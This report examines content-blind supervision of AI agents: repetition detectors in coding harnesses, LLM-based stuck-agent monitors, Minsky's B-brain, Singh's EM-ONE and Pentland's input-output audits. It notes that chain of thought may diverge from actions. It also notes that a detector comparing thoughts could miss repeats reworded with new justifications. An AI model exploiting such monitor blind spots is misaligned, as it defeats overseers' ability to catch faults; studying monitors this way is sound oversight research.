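# Content-blind supervision of AI systems: monitoring behaviour without access to a system's goals

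## What is content-blind supervision?

In content-blind supervision, a person or system supervises another system without using any knowledge of that system's goals. In the strict form, the supervisor also does not understand what the work is about. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described the strict form in *B-Brains*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Alex Pentland, a professor at MIT, argued in *The Human Strategy* (2017) that people could oversee AI without knowing how it reaches its decisions, as long as they could see its inputs and actions. Engineers now build simple supervisors of the strict kind into the software that runs AI agents.

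A coding agent trying to fix a bug may run a test command, get an error, and then keep running the identical command and getting the same error. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that handles this case. The program counts how many of the agent's most recent commands in a row are identical. After five identical failures, it inserts a message that repetition will not work. After eight, it ends the run, which could otherwise have continued to the 300-step limit.

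The program has no copy of the bug report, and it would count in the same way if the agent were installing a database. Its only information about how the work is going is a flag, set by the agent's tools, that shows whether each command failed.

In this report, the *supervisor* is whatever watches another system, the *supervised system*, and may interrupt, redirect or report it.

### Detecting and correcting

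The counting program detects a fault and then tries to correct the agent's course. Detection here only requires comparing strings of text. Correction is harder because, without the goal, the supervisor has no basis for saying what the agent should do instead. The program therefore inserts a vague message telling the agent to read the error, try a different command or reconsider its plan. The agent chooses the next step because it has the bug report.

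In a *closed loop*, the supervisor reports back to the supervised system, which then acts on the report. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, uses the term for a coding system that detects a repeated failure, tells the model to take a different action, and then monitors what the model does next. Other designs can send the problem to the user or a different model. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns the agent at the third identical call, then pauses and asks the user if the agent repeats it. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, offers a setting that hands the next turn to a stronger model. In all these designs, the supervisor passes the decision to a person or model that has access to the goal.

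Neither Fan and colleagues nor Lewis isolates the detector's effect on the quality of the work. Fan and colleagues kept their detector on in every condition they compared. In Lewis's test of a model with little working memory, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 software tasks, but the version that scored 72 also shortened old tool results to save space and guarded against several predictable command errors. A supervisor can detect problems well and still fail to correct them, so detection and correction need separate evidence.

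### Agents, logs and false alarms

A *language model* is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text. A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as ones that open files or run commands. The software around the model, called a *harness*, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. The agent works in turns. In Fan and colleagues' harness, each turn consists of a reasoning step, an action and an observation of the result. An agent repairing a bug might spend its early turns searching for the relevant code and its later turns editing and testing.

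The *action log* is the harness's record of which tool the agent called in each of these turns, with what arguments, and what came back. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. It is the model's own account of what it is doing, and it may not match the actions.

A supervisor's designer therefore has to decide which of the two it should read, and the choice matters even for a task as simple as counting repeats. According to its documentation, the repeat detector in OpenHands, a software kit for building coding agents, compares actions by tool name, content and accompanying thought. Taken literally, this means an agent could issue the same command four times with four differently worded justifications, and the detector would not count them as repeats. Fan and colleagues compare only the tool name and the arguments, so their detector would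 count all four commands as repeats and send its reminder at the fifth.

A *false alarm* is a warning raised when nothing is wrong. The OpenHands documentation includes an unintended example in its demonstration of the detector. A user tells an agent to list the contents of a directory five times in a row, and the detector flags the agent as stuck after the fourth listing, even though the agent is doing what the user asked.

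Agents also repeat steps on more ordinary requests than this one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out technical investigations, classified the faults in successful and failed runs. For one model, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, and the paper suggests that some repetition may be natural when exploring a problem. These figures rule out treating every repeated step as a fault, but they do not give a false-alarm rate for the strict counting rule, because they cover a looser kind of repetition than eight identical failures in a row.

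Designers can reduce false alarms by letting people who understand the task adjust the alarms. OpenRouter, for example, lets users downgrade the alarm for a tool whose repeated calls they know are harmless. The detector itself remains content-blind.

### What a supervisor may lack

"Blind" can mean several things, and arguments about supervision go wrong when they slide between them. A supervisor may lack:

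- **The system's goals.** The supervisor has no statement of what the system is trying to bring about, or has one and does not use it.
- **The meaning of its work.** The supervisor cannot connect what it observes with anything in the world. It might register that two commands are identical without any notion of what a command does.
- **Its internal workings.** The supervisor has no view of the processes that turn the system's inputs into its actions.

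A supervisor can lack one of these and have the others. A tax inspector understands what a company's invoices mean but may not know what its directors are planning. Having access to a system's internal workings is also different from understanding them. Minsky's B-brain is connected only to the inside of another part of the mind, the A-brain, but according to the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, it can do its job without understanding how the A-brain works.

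The table adds two supervisors to those of Minsky and Pentland. A repetition detector is a program like the one in the opening example. An output-only judge is a language model that evaluates finished work without seeing the instructions or source material the work had to follow.

| Supervisor | What it reads | The system's goals | The meaning of the work | The internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
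| Minsky's B-brain | Activity inside the A-brain | Lacks | Lacks | Has access, without understanding |
| Pentland's auditor | What the AI took in and what it decided | Does not use | Has | Lacks |
| Repetition detector | The action log | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks |
| Output-only judge | The finished output | Lacks | Has in part | Lacks |

Minsky's B-brain has access to the inside of the system it supervises but not to the world, while Pentland's auditors have access only to the system's dealings with the world. Pentland holds that it doesn't matter if the AI is "infinitely complex". To judge whether a decision discriminates against someone, the auditors also need to know what the decision was about and have a standard of fairness, neither of which the B-brain needs.

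So evidence for one proposal is not necessarily evidence for the other. Suppose two AI systems make the same decisions on the same loan applications, one by weighing income and the other through confused steps that happen to produce the same answers. Pentland's auditor could not tell them apart. A B-brain might, but it would not detect a problem with an orderly process that refused loans to everyone in one district.

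The repetition detector differs from both proposals because it uses an external record, like the auditor, but works without interpreting it, like the B-brain. If it works, that would support Minsky's claim that a supervisor can recognise when a system is going in circles without knowing the system's goals. It would not support the idea that access to the system's internals makes this possible, since the detector has none.

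Blindness also comes in degrees. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a monitor that is a language model. A simple rule first flags a coding agent as possibly stuck, and the monitor then reads a digest of up to 24 recent actions, containing commands, search patterns, the names of edited files and the pattern of errors. The digest omits file contents and the task text. The monitor is instructed to judge only the workflow, and to leave the agent alone if there is any sign of progress. This is much less blind than counting, because the monitor can learn something about the task from the file names, and its instructions define a stuck agent partly by a lack of progress towards passing tests, which is a very general goal.

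### Why accept the blindness?

The argument for content-blind supervision applies when a supervisor lacks a full and accurate account of the system's goal or cannot understand its work, or when getting either would take too many resources. It would be strange to ignore this information if it were readily available.

Sometimes a system's goal is unknown, or the stated goal is wrong. Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers, none of which is labelled as the model's goal. A supervisor can ask the model, but then it depends on the honesty and self-knowledge of the system it is supposed to check. A milder form of this problem occurs in everyday engineering. The agents in the study by Fan and colleagues could keep a to-do list and mark their own tasks as completed. A supervisor that relied on that list would inherit any mistake in it, so the repetition detector uses the tool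 log instead.

The work may also be beyond the supervisor's understanding. In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that accurate monitoring of advanced AI is impossible, even by another AI, because advanced systems can produce solutions and behaviour that people cannot comprehend, and people react too slowly to intervene in time. But his definition of monitoring requires the monitor to understand the system and predict its dangerous capabilities before they appear. The aim of content-blind supervision is only to notice that something has already started to go wrong, which could be possible even if his argument is entirely correct. His point about reaction times counts against having people inspect each decision as it happens, but it has little force against automated supervision, such as a program that tallies commands.

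In his *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky defines "exploitation" as one part of the mind using another without understanding how it works. He calls this the most common relationship between such parts, because it is so hard for them to understand one another.

Privacy is another reason. A hospital might want an outside firm to watch its AI agents for malfunctions without letting the firm read patients' records. A digest like the one in *TokenEconomizer* would partly allow this, although the paper is about cost, and commands and file names can reveal a lot. Privacy favours the strict form of supervision and is a problem for Pentland's, because his auditors must know what the system decided and on what evidence, which in a hospital is the patient's record.

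The most practical reason for content-blind supervision is that one supervisor may have to serve many tasks. Fan and colleagues used the same detector, with the same thresholds, for four models on 500 software bugs and 89 command-line jobs. Nobody had to write a description of success for each task first. Minsky similarly compared the B-brain to a management consultant, who can assess how a client works without mastering the client's profession. The comparison is somewhat inexact, since a consultant usually asks what the client wants.

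### Which faults leave a mark?

Whether a piece of behaviour is a fault generally depends on both the behaviour and the goal, but a content-blind supervisor has only the behaviour, or some record of it. If the recorded behaviour would be a fault under one goal and correct under another, any rule that uses only the record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. For example, the five directory listings are a malfunction if the user wanted a bug repaired, but correct if the user asked for five listings. Refining the counting cannot distinguish these cases, because the record is the same.

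A content-blind rule can be useful even if it sometimes stops an agent that is doing what its user asked. Suppose 95 of every 100 streaks of suspicious behaviour come from stuck agents and five from agents following odd instructions. A rule that stopped all of them would be wrong five times, but many users would accept that to avoid paying for the other 95. How well the rule works depends on how often people set goals that make the suspicious pattern correct, and on how much harm it does to interrupt one of those agents by mistake.

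Faults that look like good work are a worse problem. For example, an agent misreads a bug report and repairs something else. It searches the code, makes an edit, runs the tests it thinks are relevant, sees them pass and stops. A competent agent assigned that other repair would have produced the same log entries. The repetition detector finds no repetition, and a supervisor that could see the agent's inner processes might find nothing wrong with them.

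The usefulness of content-blind supervision therefore depends on which faults a supervisor can detect without knowing the system's goal, which is an empirical question.

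## How was Minsky's B-brain meant to help a system whose goals it did not know?

In *B-Brains*, section 6.4 of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky named five conditions that a B-brain might learn to recognise and gave a remedy for each. The section is short and reports no experiments.

The book treats a mind as a large collection of *agents*, which are far simpler than the language-model agents described above. In *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), Push Singh, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Minsky, compares an agent to a subroutine in a computer program. Everything the mind does consists of turning agents on and off.

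The B-brain deals only with the inside of the A-brain, which deals with the outside world. When a child stacks blocks, A receives the sight of the blocks and moves the child's hand. B receives only a changing pattern of active and inactive agents in A, and it can alter that pattern by switching some agents off.

The first two columns of the table paraphrase Minsky's five entries. The third gives cases in which B's remedy would be a mistake.

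| What B recognises in A | What B does about it | When the remedy would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A seems to be repeating itself | Makes A stop and do something else | The task is repetitive |
| A seems disordered and confused | Inhibits the activity | A is in the messy early stage of a hard problem |
| A does something that B "considers good" | Makes A remember it | B's standards differ from what A needs |
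| A is taken up with too much detail | Makes A take a higher-level view | A is proofreading |
| A is not being specific enough | Focuses A on lower-level details | A is making a rough plan |

The last two entries seem to require knowledge of the task. B could probably tell how detailed A's work was, because Minsky thought that agents are arranged in levels and that a mental process usually works within a limited range of them, which the *Glossary and Bibliography* calls a *level-band*. B might therefore detect that A had spent a long time near the bottom level, but it could not tell from this that A should be working at a different one.

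The two entries make more sense as things to try when A is stuck. If A has been working on details, B moves it to a more general level, and if A has been working in generalities, B moves it to a more detailed one. In *Thinking*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) gives much the same advice to a person who is bogged down in details or whose description of a problem is too vague. On this reading, B has to diagnose only that A is getting nowhere, and A's level of detail determines which remedy to try.

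B is connected to the place where A's goals are, so it is slightly odd to describe B as having no idea of them. The *Glossary and Bibliography* defines a goal as a representation, inside some part of the mind, of a final state that this part works to bring about. B does not know A's goals because it cannot read that representation. In *In-Sight*, section 6.11 of the same book, Minsky argues that different parts of the brain represent things differently and share no common code, so most pairs of agents cannot communicate at all.

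### Supervising how A learns

B was also meant to experiment on A, much as A experiments on the objects around it, and to supervise how A learns, either by changing A directly or by influencing A's own learning processes. The 1986 text gives no example, but Minsky's *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, contains something close to one.

An artificial neural network can learn by making small adjustments that improve a score. It can get stuck where every small adjustment makes the score worse, even though a much better arrangement exists. Minsky conjectured that it would help to copy the internal units with substantial connections, change one copy enough to make it develop differently, and later remove the copies that had not become distinct.

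Minsky does not assign this job to a B-brain, but a supervisor could do it without knowing whether the network was learning to recognise faces or handwriting. It would need to see that the score had stopped improving. This would work only because someone who understood the task had already defined a numerical score for success.

### The version in an essay on jokes

Minsky (1980) described the two brains six years before the book, in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, an essay on why people laugh at nonsense. He argued that everyday reasoning breaks down in many ways and nobody can repair it in general, so each person accumulates *censors*, agents that suppress kinds of thinking that have gone wrong before. The essay presents the A-brain and B-brain as the wiring that censors would need. Minsky writes that B probably cannot know what events in A mean, but it can recognise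 that A is "meandering, circling, or confused".

The essay is more specific than the book about when B should act. A simple censor stops a bad event once it occurs, but a better one recognises the states that usually come before it, which Minsky calls *precursors*, and acts then. To learn these precursors, the censor needs a short-term memory of what has just happened and a long-term memory to store the result. Acting early is also easier, because a precursor usually leads to several possible next steps, and blocking one leaves the others available.

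A store of precursors consists of particular states of one particular A, and Minsky thought a person might need millions of censors to avoid nonsense. A B that relied on such a store would still not understand A's work, but that store would be of little use in supervising a different system. The counting program in Fan and colleagues' study, by contrast, could move from software bugs to command-line jobs because it used no information about either.

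### The argument and its weak points

Minsky does not lay out his case for the B-brain as a formal argument, but it seems to need these premises:

1. Some failures have the same form in every subject.
2. B can learn to recognise that form from the activity inside A.
3. A simple remedy often helps, even if B does not know the subject.

Singh supports the first premise by noting that looping and meandering can occur in any problem-solving method that involves search. Whatever a system is searching for, it can return to possibilities it has already tried.

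The premise is more doubtful for meandering. In the 1980 essay, Minsky describes a reasoner who aimlessly derives billions of conclusions, all logical but none relevant to any goal. B cannot recognise this as a failure because it cannot check whether a conclusion is relevant to a goal. It could look for a symptom, perhaps frequent jumps between unconnected groups of agents, but someone browsing in a library for ideas might show the same symptom.

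Even when a failure has a recognisable pattern, good reasoning may have the same pattern. One of Minsky's examples is a child who reasons that ten is nearly eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, and concludes that ten is nearly a hundred. Each step looks fine. Minsky says that people learn not to repeat a "near" deduction more than a few times in one argument, and eventually suspect that they should not use any method of inference too many times. He admits that he has no elegant answer to where the limit should be.

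A supervisor could apply that rule by counting, without understanding numbers or nearness. But suppose the child reasons instead that ten is less than eleven, eleven is less than twelve, and so on, so ten is less than a hundred. This chain has the same shape and length, and its conclusion is true. To treat the two chains differently, the supervisor would have to know something about what "near" and "less than" mean.

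The second premise conflicts with Minsky's own warning in *In-Sight* that nobody can use data without at least the beginnings of a theory. He says that sensing every detail of their own brain activity would not teach a person how to understand it, and might make the task harder because there would be so much to interpret. B is in roughly the same position when it observes A.

For example, B has to decide what counts as a repetition. In a note to the 1980 essay, Minsky writes that he does not expect the entire brain ever to return to the same state. Only a *partial* state recurs, meaning the state of some subset of the agents. If B compares too many agents, it will never find a repetition, and if it compares too few, it will find repetitions constantly. The OpenHands detector required a small version of this choice, and it compares an agent's accompanying thoughts as well as its commands.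 So B needs a theory of A, or at least of which parts of A matter, but not a theory of the world.

Minsky's main example in *In-Sight* also gives some support to the idea that B could help a system without understanding it. Biofeedback devices make signals from the body visible or audible, and they often help people control muscles and glands that they cannot normally control on purpose, even though the users never come to understand the circuits involved. However, the user of such a device generally knows which signal to attend to and which way it should move, and B would have to get this information from somewhere.

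Minsky supports the third premise with the point about precursors. If A has several options, suppressing one of them does little harm and may be enough to get A moving. This is plausible for a system with many methods. The argument fails if A has only one workable method, or if the suppressed agents were doing something necessary and the fault lay elsewhere. Neither the book nor the essay shows how often either happens, so "often" in the third premise is a guess.

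### What would teach B?

Minsky repeatedly says that B "could learn" to do its job, but in the 1988 report he also points out that every learning system needs signals indicating what to learn. If B has no access to A's goals, it is hard to see what signal would show that an intervention had worked.

B might learn partly from A's confusion. The 1980 essay suggests that a child doesn't need a parent to point out its worst failures of reasoning, because losing control of one's thoughts is frightening in itself. If A produces a similar alarm when it becomes confused, B can learn what usually comes before it. B will learn nothing this way about errors that don't trigger the alarm, such as when A misreads a bug report and fixes the wrong thing.

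B might also steer A away from hard problems if it learned only to prevent confusion, because hard problems are confusing. Minsky speculates that something like this happens to schoolchildren. Their bad experiences with paradoxes and unanswerable questions may produce what he calls "cognitive phobias", in which a child refuses to learn a subject and insists that learning it would be impossible.

A signal of success would be more useful. In another note to the essay, Minsky conjectures that the brain produces one common signal, pleasure, when it meets any of many different needs. This would let one part of the mind tell that it had satisfied another part's need without understanding which need it was, or why. Minsky does not connect this idea with the B-brain, but B could use such a signal to compare the patterns that come before success with those that come before failure, without having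 to read any goals.

Such a B would use a little information about A's goals, namely whether A had just achieved one. It might need this only while learning, and afterwards work from A's activity alone. If the signal comes when A merely believes it has succeeded, B will learn to treat A's mistakes as successes.

Finally, B could have standards of its own. The third entry in Minsky's list assumes this, since B makes A remember whatever B "considers good". Minsky does not say where these standards come from, but evolution might supply them in an animal, and a designer in a machine. If B decides what A remembers, it has a good deal of power over what A becomes, but it cannot check that it is using this power to A's benefit because it does not know A's goals.

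### The consultant

The comparison with a management consultant, which *B-Brains* extends to counsellors and psychologists, makes Minsky's idea plausible, but a consultant knows something about the client's work, while B doesn't know what the system it watches is trying to do. A consultant who has never studied dentistry still knows what dentists are for and can see that patients are waiting too long. The client has also usually asked for help, so the consultant starts with a complaint, whereas B has to decide for itself that something is wrong.

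A closer comparison might be someone who hears a factory machine through a wall. They could learn that a certain grinding noise tends to come before a breakdown without knowing what the machine makes. But they would need to have heard some breakdowns and known that they were breakdowns.

In the 1988 paper, Minsky argues that the managing parts of a mind cannot deal with all the small details of what happens inside their subordinates, so they must work from summaries that the subordinates prepare. Summaries would keep A's activity from overwhelming B, but B would then depend on A for its information. If A were confused, its summary might well be confused too, or make the work look more orderly than it is.

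### Nuisance and instability

One of the two dangers Minsky names in *B-Brains* is that B may become a nuisance by interrupting useful repetition, as when A is adding a long column of numbers. He suggests that this could be why a person used to more variety finds such work boring and hard to concentrate on.

The other danger is that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely. Minsky does not explain how, but one possibility is that B inhibits some of A's agents because A looks disordered. A detects the interference and tries to work around it, which makes its activity look more disordered, so B inhibits more agents. This can happen even if neither brain is faulty, as long as each reacts to the other faster than the original problem can settle.

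Minsky also suggests adding a C-brain to watch the B-brain, and so on. A C-brain might detect that B had applied the same remedy ten times without changing what followed. But C would be one step further from the world than B, and would need its own source of learning signals. Minsky returns to this in the 1988 report, where he says that designers will have to decide "who will watch those watchers". He does not say where the series should stop.

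### Critics, selectors and the return of goals

In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky replaced the single B-brain with many specialised supervisors. According to the draft chapter *Thinking*, a *critic* is a part of the mind that recognises one type of problem, and a *selector* then switches on a way of thinking that suits it. For example, if a problem seems unfamiliar, the mind should describe it differently, and if it seems too complex, the mind should try a simpler problem.

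Some critics watch other critics. If too many critics respond at once, a higher-level critic calls for a more detailed description of the problem, and after a series of failures it switches to a different set of critics. This gives the C-brain specific tasks. An imaginary psychiatrist in the chapter warns that a mind with too many active critics would keep changing its state too quickly, and that one whose critics had stopped working would get stuck.

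Several of the new critics could have worked in a B-brain. One detects that the mind has repeated the same thing several times, and concludes that some "mental manager" is incompetent. But another critic in the same group detects that achieving a subgoal has not achieved the goal it was meant to serve, and calls for a different way of dividing up the problem. A third, at the level below, detects that achieving one goal has made another harder, and recommends trying them in the opposite order. These last two critics need some access to the goals and the relations between them.

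A case in the chapter shows why Minsky might have wanted this. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient, Elliot, who lost parts of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. If someone asked Elliot to sort documents, he might spend the whole day carefully reading one of them. Minsky suggests that the operation had damaged some of Elliot's critics, or their connections.

Elliot's reading looks like the fourth entry in the 1986 list, too much detail. However, Damasio describes Elliot as carrying out one step too well "at the expense of the overall purpose". A B-brain would have observed careful, orderly reading. It might have intervened because the reading went on for so long, but then it would also have intervened if someone had asked Elliot to read the document carefully.

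Singh built part of this later design as a program that controls simulated robots, described in his doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005). The full plan has six layers of critics. The lowest layer responds to problems in the world, and each higher layer responds to problems in the layers beneath it. Singh implemented the bottom three. The critics draw on a library of short stories in which characters want things, act and see the results.

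One critic responds when a robot wants something to be true and observes that it is false. It looks for a story in which an action made something similar true, and proposes that action. The critic has blanks for the robot, the thing it wants and the action, so the programmer does not have to specify the goal in advance. The same critic can serve many tasks, which was one attraction of content-blind supervision, but it reads the goal each time.

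Critics in Singh's program EM-ONE can read the goal because every critic and story uses the same notation. Minsky's B-brain could not, largely because he believed that the parts of a mind have no common language.

The thesis describes two robots, Green and Pink, building a table. Green has only one arm, fails to attach a leg and calls for help. Pink sees Green holding a stick beside a half-built table, infers that Green is taking the table apart, and starts to remove another leg. Pink is not repeating itself, and its activity may be orderly. Green can see the mistake because its critics have access to its goals. Green tries again to attach the leg while Pink watches, and Pink works out the real plan.

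The parts of EM-ONE most like the B-brain are its *reflective* critics, which read a record of what the other critics have been doing. They can detect, for example, that the system predicted an action would succeed but the action failed. A critic doesn't need to know the system's goal to find this fault, since it only has to compare what the system expected with what happened. But the critics that manage the whole process also receive reports of how much progress the system has made on its current problem, which a B-brain would not have had.

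Singh shows in one detailed scenario that the parts can work together, and leaves evaluation methods to the chapter on future work. The thesis does not compare robots that have reflective critics with robots that lack them, or critics that can read goals with critics that cannot. It therefore does not measure how much less Minsky's supervisor could help because it did not know the system's goals.

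## What did Pentland mean by watching what an AI takes in and what it does?

Pentland bases his proposal on the idea that AI can do nothing without data. In his essay *The Human Strategy*, he argues that whoever controls the data therefore controls the AI. A version later appeared in the book *Possible Minds*.

The essay is informal and leaves out most of the engineering, but the procedure would go roughly like this. An organisation that makes decisions with an AI keeps an *input-output record*, a log of what the system received and what it decided. The organisation runs the system in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where outsiders can see everything that goes in and comes out. People with a stake in the decisions then examine them. They might ask whether a decision discriminates against someone, whether it is the sort of thing they want, or whether it is just "a little weird".

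Pentland calls this approach *open algorithms*, a name he also uses for a way of producing public statistics from company and government data. Everyone with a stake can check where the data came from and what questions the analysts ask of it, and the analysts publish the results, as with a census.

The auditors understand the decisions and judge them by human standards. They don't need to know the system's goals because they are checking rules that apply whatever the goal is. If a bank's system discriminates, it doesn't matter whether its goal was to maximise profit or minimise defaults. Checking the system's competence this way would be harder, because to decide whether a loan was a mistake, as opposed to unfair, an auditor has to know what the bank wanted from it.

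### The comparison with courts and bureaucracies

Pentland compares AI systems to regulators and government departments. A department takes in laws, works out what they imply and makes decisions that affect people's lives. Citizens' only control over it is to elect someone different. Pentland wants everyone with a stake to be able to examine every decision. He makes the same complaint about courts, whose fairness nobody can judge without reliable data on their cases and rulings.

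He also recalls a discussion at Oxford where someone listed the horrible things AI might do. A justice minister from an East African country agreed, but said almost anything would be better than the current system. Pentland therefore sets a fairly modest standard for AI. He wants people to hold AI and governments to account in the same way.

The comparison gives some support to his claim that the complexity of an AI doesn't matter. Nobody can trace how a judge's brain arrives at a sentence, but a researcher with the case files can still check whether the judge gives one group longer sentences for the same crimes. However, judges often have to explain their decisions, and appeal courts can check the explanations. Pentland's auditors would have only the evidence and the decision.

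Complexity matters more if the auditors want to know what the system will do next. If a bank approves everyone who earns above a certain amount, an auditor can work out the rule from a modest number of decisions and predict the rest. With a complicated system, a million acceptable decisions might not show how it would treat an unusual applicant. Pentland says in the same essay that the AI of the time had no sense of context and might do something "completely bonkers" when its inputs were new. So his claim is reasonable for judging past decisions, but it gives little confidence about future ones.

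### An audit of a loan system

Suppose a bank's AI decides on loan applications from two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it approves 70% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants.

| | High-income applicants | Approvals at 70% | Low-income applicants | Approvals at 20% | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 560 | 200 | 40 | 600 |
| Group B | 500 | 350 | 500 | 100 | 450 |

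Group B's approval rate is 45% and group A's is 60%, a ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths guideline for hiring, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of an adverse effect on the group with the lower rate. The guideline concerns employment, but an auditor could apply the same test to the bank's approval rates, and the bank would not pass it.

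The bank would reply that it treats people with similar incomes alike, and the table supports this. The disagreement is about whether income is a fair reason to refuse a loan. The bank can argue that income affects whether people can repay, while a critic can argue that if group B earns less because employers discriminated against it, the bank is passing that discrimination on. More log entries would not settle this, so people have to decide it.

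An input-output record might not even be enough to reveal the disparity. The bank may have withheld group membership from the AI, perhaps to be fair. In that case the log of inputs doesn't show which group each person belongs to, and the auditors have to get that information elsewhere.

The equal rates within each income band also do not prove that the system ignores group membership. The bands are wide, so if group B's high-income applicants earn more on average than group A's, the system may be applying a higher income standard to group B while approving 70% of both. Auditors could test for this in a sandbox by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group or something closely associated with it, such as an address. Pentland does not describe this test, but it needs only the access he asks for.

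Finally, the record does not show how to fix the problem. If the bank approved about 29% of low-income applicants in both groups instead of 20%, the ratio would rise to 0.8 and the bank would pass. Whether it should depends partly on how many of the new borrowers would repay, and a log of inputs and decisions doesn't include what happened after each decision.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI developer platform Hugging Face, told a panel that evaluators should measure both a system's behaviour and its impact on people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026). He also opposed limiting evaluation to a short list of approved organisations, because members of the public may notice problems that experts miss. Pentland similarly wants to involve everyone with a stake.

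### Pentland's work on signals without words

Pentland's earlier research was much closer to Minsky's idea, because it ignored the content of conversations. In the late 1990s his group at MIT developed *sociometers*, badges about the size of a deck of cards. MIT News reported in 2010 that each badge contained a motion sensor, a microphone that picked up vocal inflection, and an infrared device that registered when two wearers were face to face. The researchers looked for patterns in movement, tone and turn-taking.

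The group could use these patterns to predict, with 70 to 80% accuracy, which pairs at a speed-dating event would exchange phone numbers and which people at a business meeting would exchange cards. Pentland's book *Honest Signals* (2008) covers this research. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people exchanged numbers or cards. If 75% of pairs did not exchange numbers, a program that always guessed "no" would be right 75% of the time.

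Pentland (2005) made the stronger claim in *Tribal Mind* that measurements of this kind accounted for between 30% and 80% of the variance in a wide range of outcomes, including salary negotiations and dating decisions. Variance measures how much results differ from one another. The words people used in the first few minutes seemed to predict very little. He left open whether the signals caused the outcomes or were a by-product of the conversation.

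*Thin Slices of Negotiation* (Curhan and Pentland, 2007) describes the salary negotiations. In each of 56 pairs of business students, one student played a middle manager who wanted a transfer and the other played the vice president who had to approve it. They had up to 45 minutes to agree on eight issues, such as salary and holiday. Each option on an issue was worth a set number of points to each player, and the players saw only their own points.

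The researchers used audio recordings, not badges. A computer analysed the first five minutes of each recording and calculated four measures for each speaker:

- **Activity:** the share of the time that the person was speaking.
- **Engagement:** how much the person influenced when the other one spoke.
- **Emphasis:** how much the person's pitch and volume varied.
- **Mirroring:** how often the two exchanged utterances of less than a second, such as "OK?" and "OK!".

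Curhan and Pentland excluded four pairs who did not reach a valid agreement and two with poor recordings. For the remaining 50 pairs, a statistical model using the four measures and each player's sex and role accounted for 30% of the variance in individual scores. The figure was 36% among middle managers and 23% among vice presidents. This is impressive for a program that processed none of the words. But these percentages come from the same 50 pairs used to fit the model, so the relationship would probably be weaker in new negotiations.

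The same behaviour could predict different results in the two roles. Vice presidents who talked more at the start tended to finish with more points, but middle managers who talked more did not, and their opponents tended to do better. Mirroring was associated with higher scores only for middle managers. A supervisor that heard the sounds but didn't know who held which job could have drawn the wrong conclusion. In both roles, people who spoke with more emphasis, meaning their voices varied more, tended to get fewer points, and their opponents tended to get more.

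The program's measures could partly predict who would do better out of an agreement, but they explained none of the variance in joint points, the sum of the two players' scores. Players could raise this total by trading. Holiday was worth up to 4,000 points to the vice president and only 1,600 to the manager, while the signing bonus had the reverse values, so both could gain if each gave way on the issue worth less to them. Curhan and Pentland suggest that the result might have been different if they had not told each player to aim for the best personal deal. Another possibility is that finding a good trade depends on what people say.

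The program analysed only sound, but the researchers knew everyone's points and used them to learn which sounds mattered. A B-brain that learned from a signal of success would be in much the same position.

In one case, the badges led to a correction as well as a prediction. MIT News describes a bank's call centre whose managers staggered coffee breaks because they thought employees who talked to each other would be distracted. The badge data indicated that employees who talked regularly with colleagues were more productive. At the researchers' suggestion, the bank let people take breaks together, and average call time fell while customer satisfaction stayed the same. The badges did not need to record what people talked about, but someone had to choose call time as a sign of good work. MIT News also mentions no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

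### What the badges actually measured

In *The Promise and Perils of Wearable Sensors in Organizational Research*, Chaffin, Heidl and colleagues (2015) tested whether a commercial badge measured what researchers thought it measured. Pentland and others had used the badge in their research.

In one experiment, groups of four students read from a script while wearing badges. The script set whether each student spoke for 10 or 30 seconds in a given minute, so the researchers knew the actual speaking times. With the manufacturer's recommended software settings, the correlation between measured and actual speaking time was only 0.15 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), which was not statistically significant. The best of eight combinations of settings reached 0.36, so the measurements accounted for about 13% of the variance in speaking time. The researchers found that combination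 by comparing the results with the script, which would not be possible in an ordinary, unscripted meeting.

The badges did better over longer periods. A university research team wore them for six weeks, and the badges' ranking of who spoke most in team meetings correlated at 0.53 with the members' own ranking of who dominated the conversation. Chaffin and colleagues explain that random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of measurements. Differences between badges remain, because someone with a more sensitive microphone will always seem to talk more. When 24 badges recorded the same sounds, these differences accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance in volume.

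The badges were best at recording who spent time near whom, although they could detect each other through walls. Their map of the research team's contacts was very similar to the one the researchers drew from members' own reports, with some exceptions. The badges registered unusually frequent contact between one undergraduate and the laboratory because someone had left that student's badge there, switched on. They also counted the three hours a week that two graduate students spent in a professor's class, which the people involved apparently did not think of as time together. The badges correctly recorded that these people were in the same room, but that is not quite what researchers mean by social contact.

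These results do not directly undermine the negotiation study, which used recordings of two people in a small room. But Curhan and Pentland acknowledge a related weakness, which is that no human listeners checked whether their measures captured the behaviour they were supposed to represent. This hardly matters for speaking time, but treating a quick "OK?" and "OK!" as one person mimicking another is a larger assumption.

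### From people to AI systems

Some of this method could work for AI agents. The software around a group of agents can log when each one acts and where it sends messages, and a supervisor could look for patterns in the log without reading the messages. The log would avoid the badges' trouble with microphones and walls, but as with the professor's class, even an exact count of messages between two agents doesn't establish that they are cooperating.

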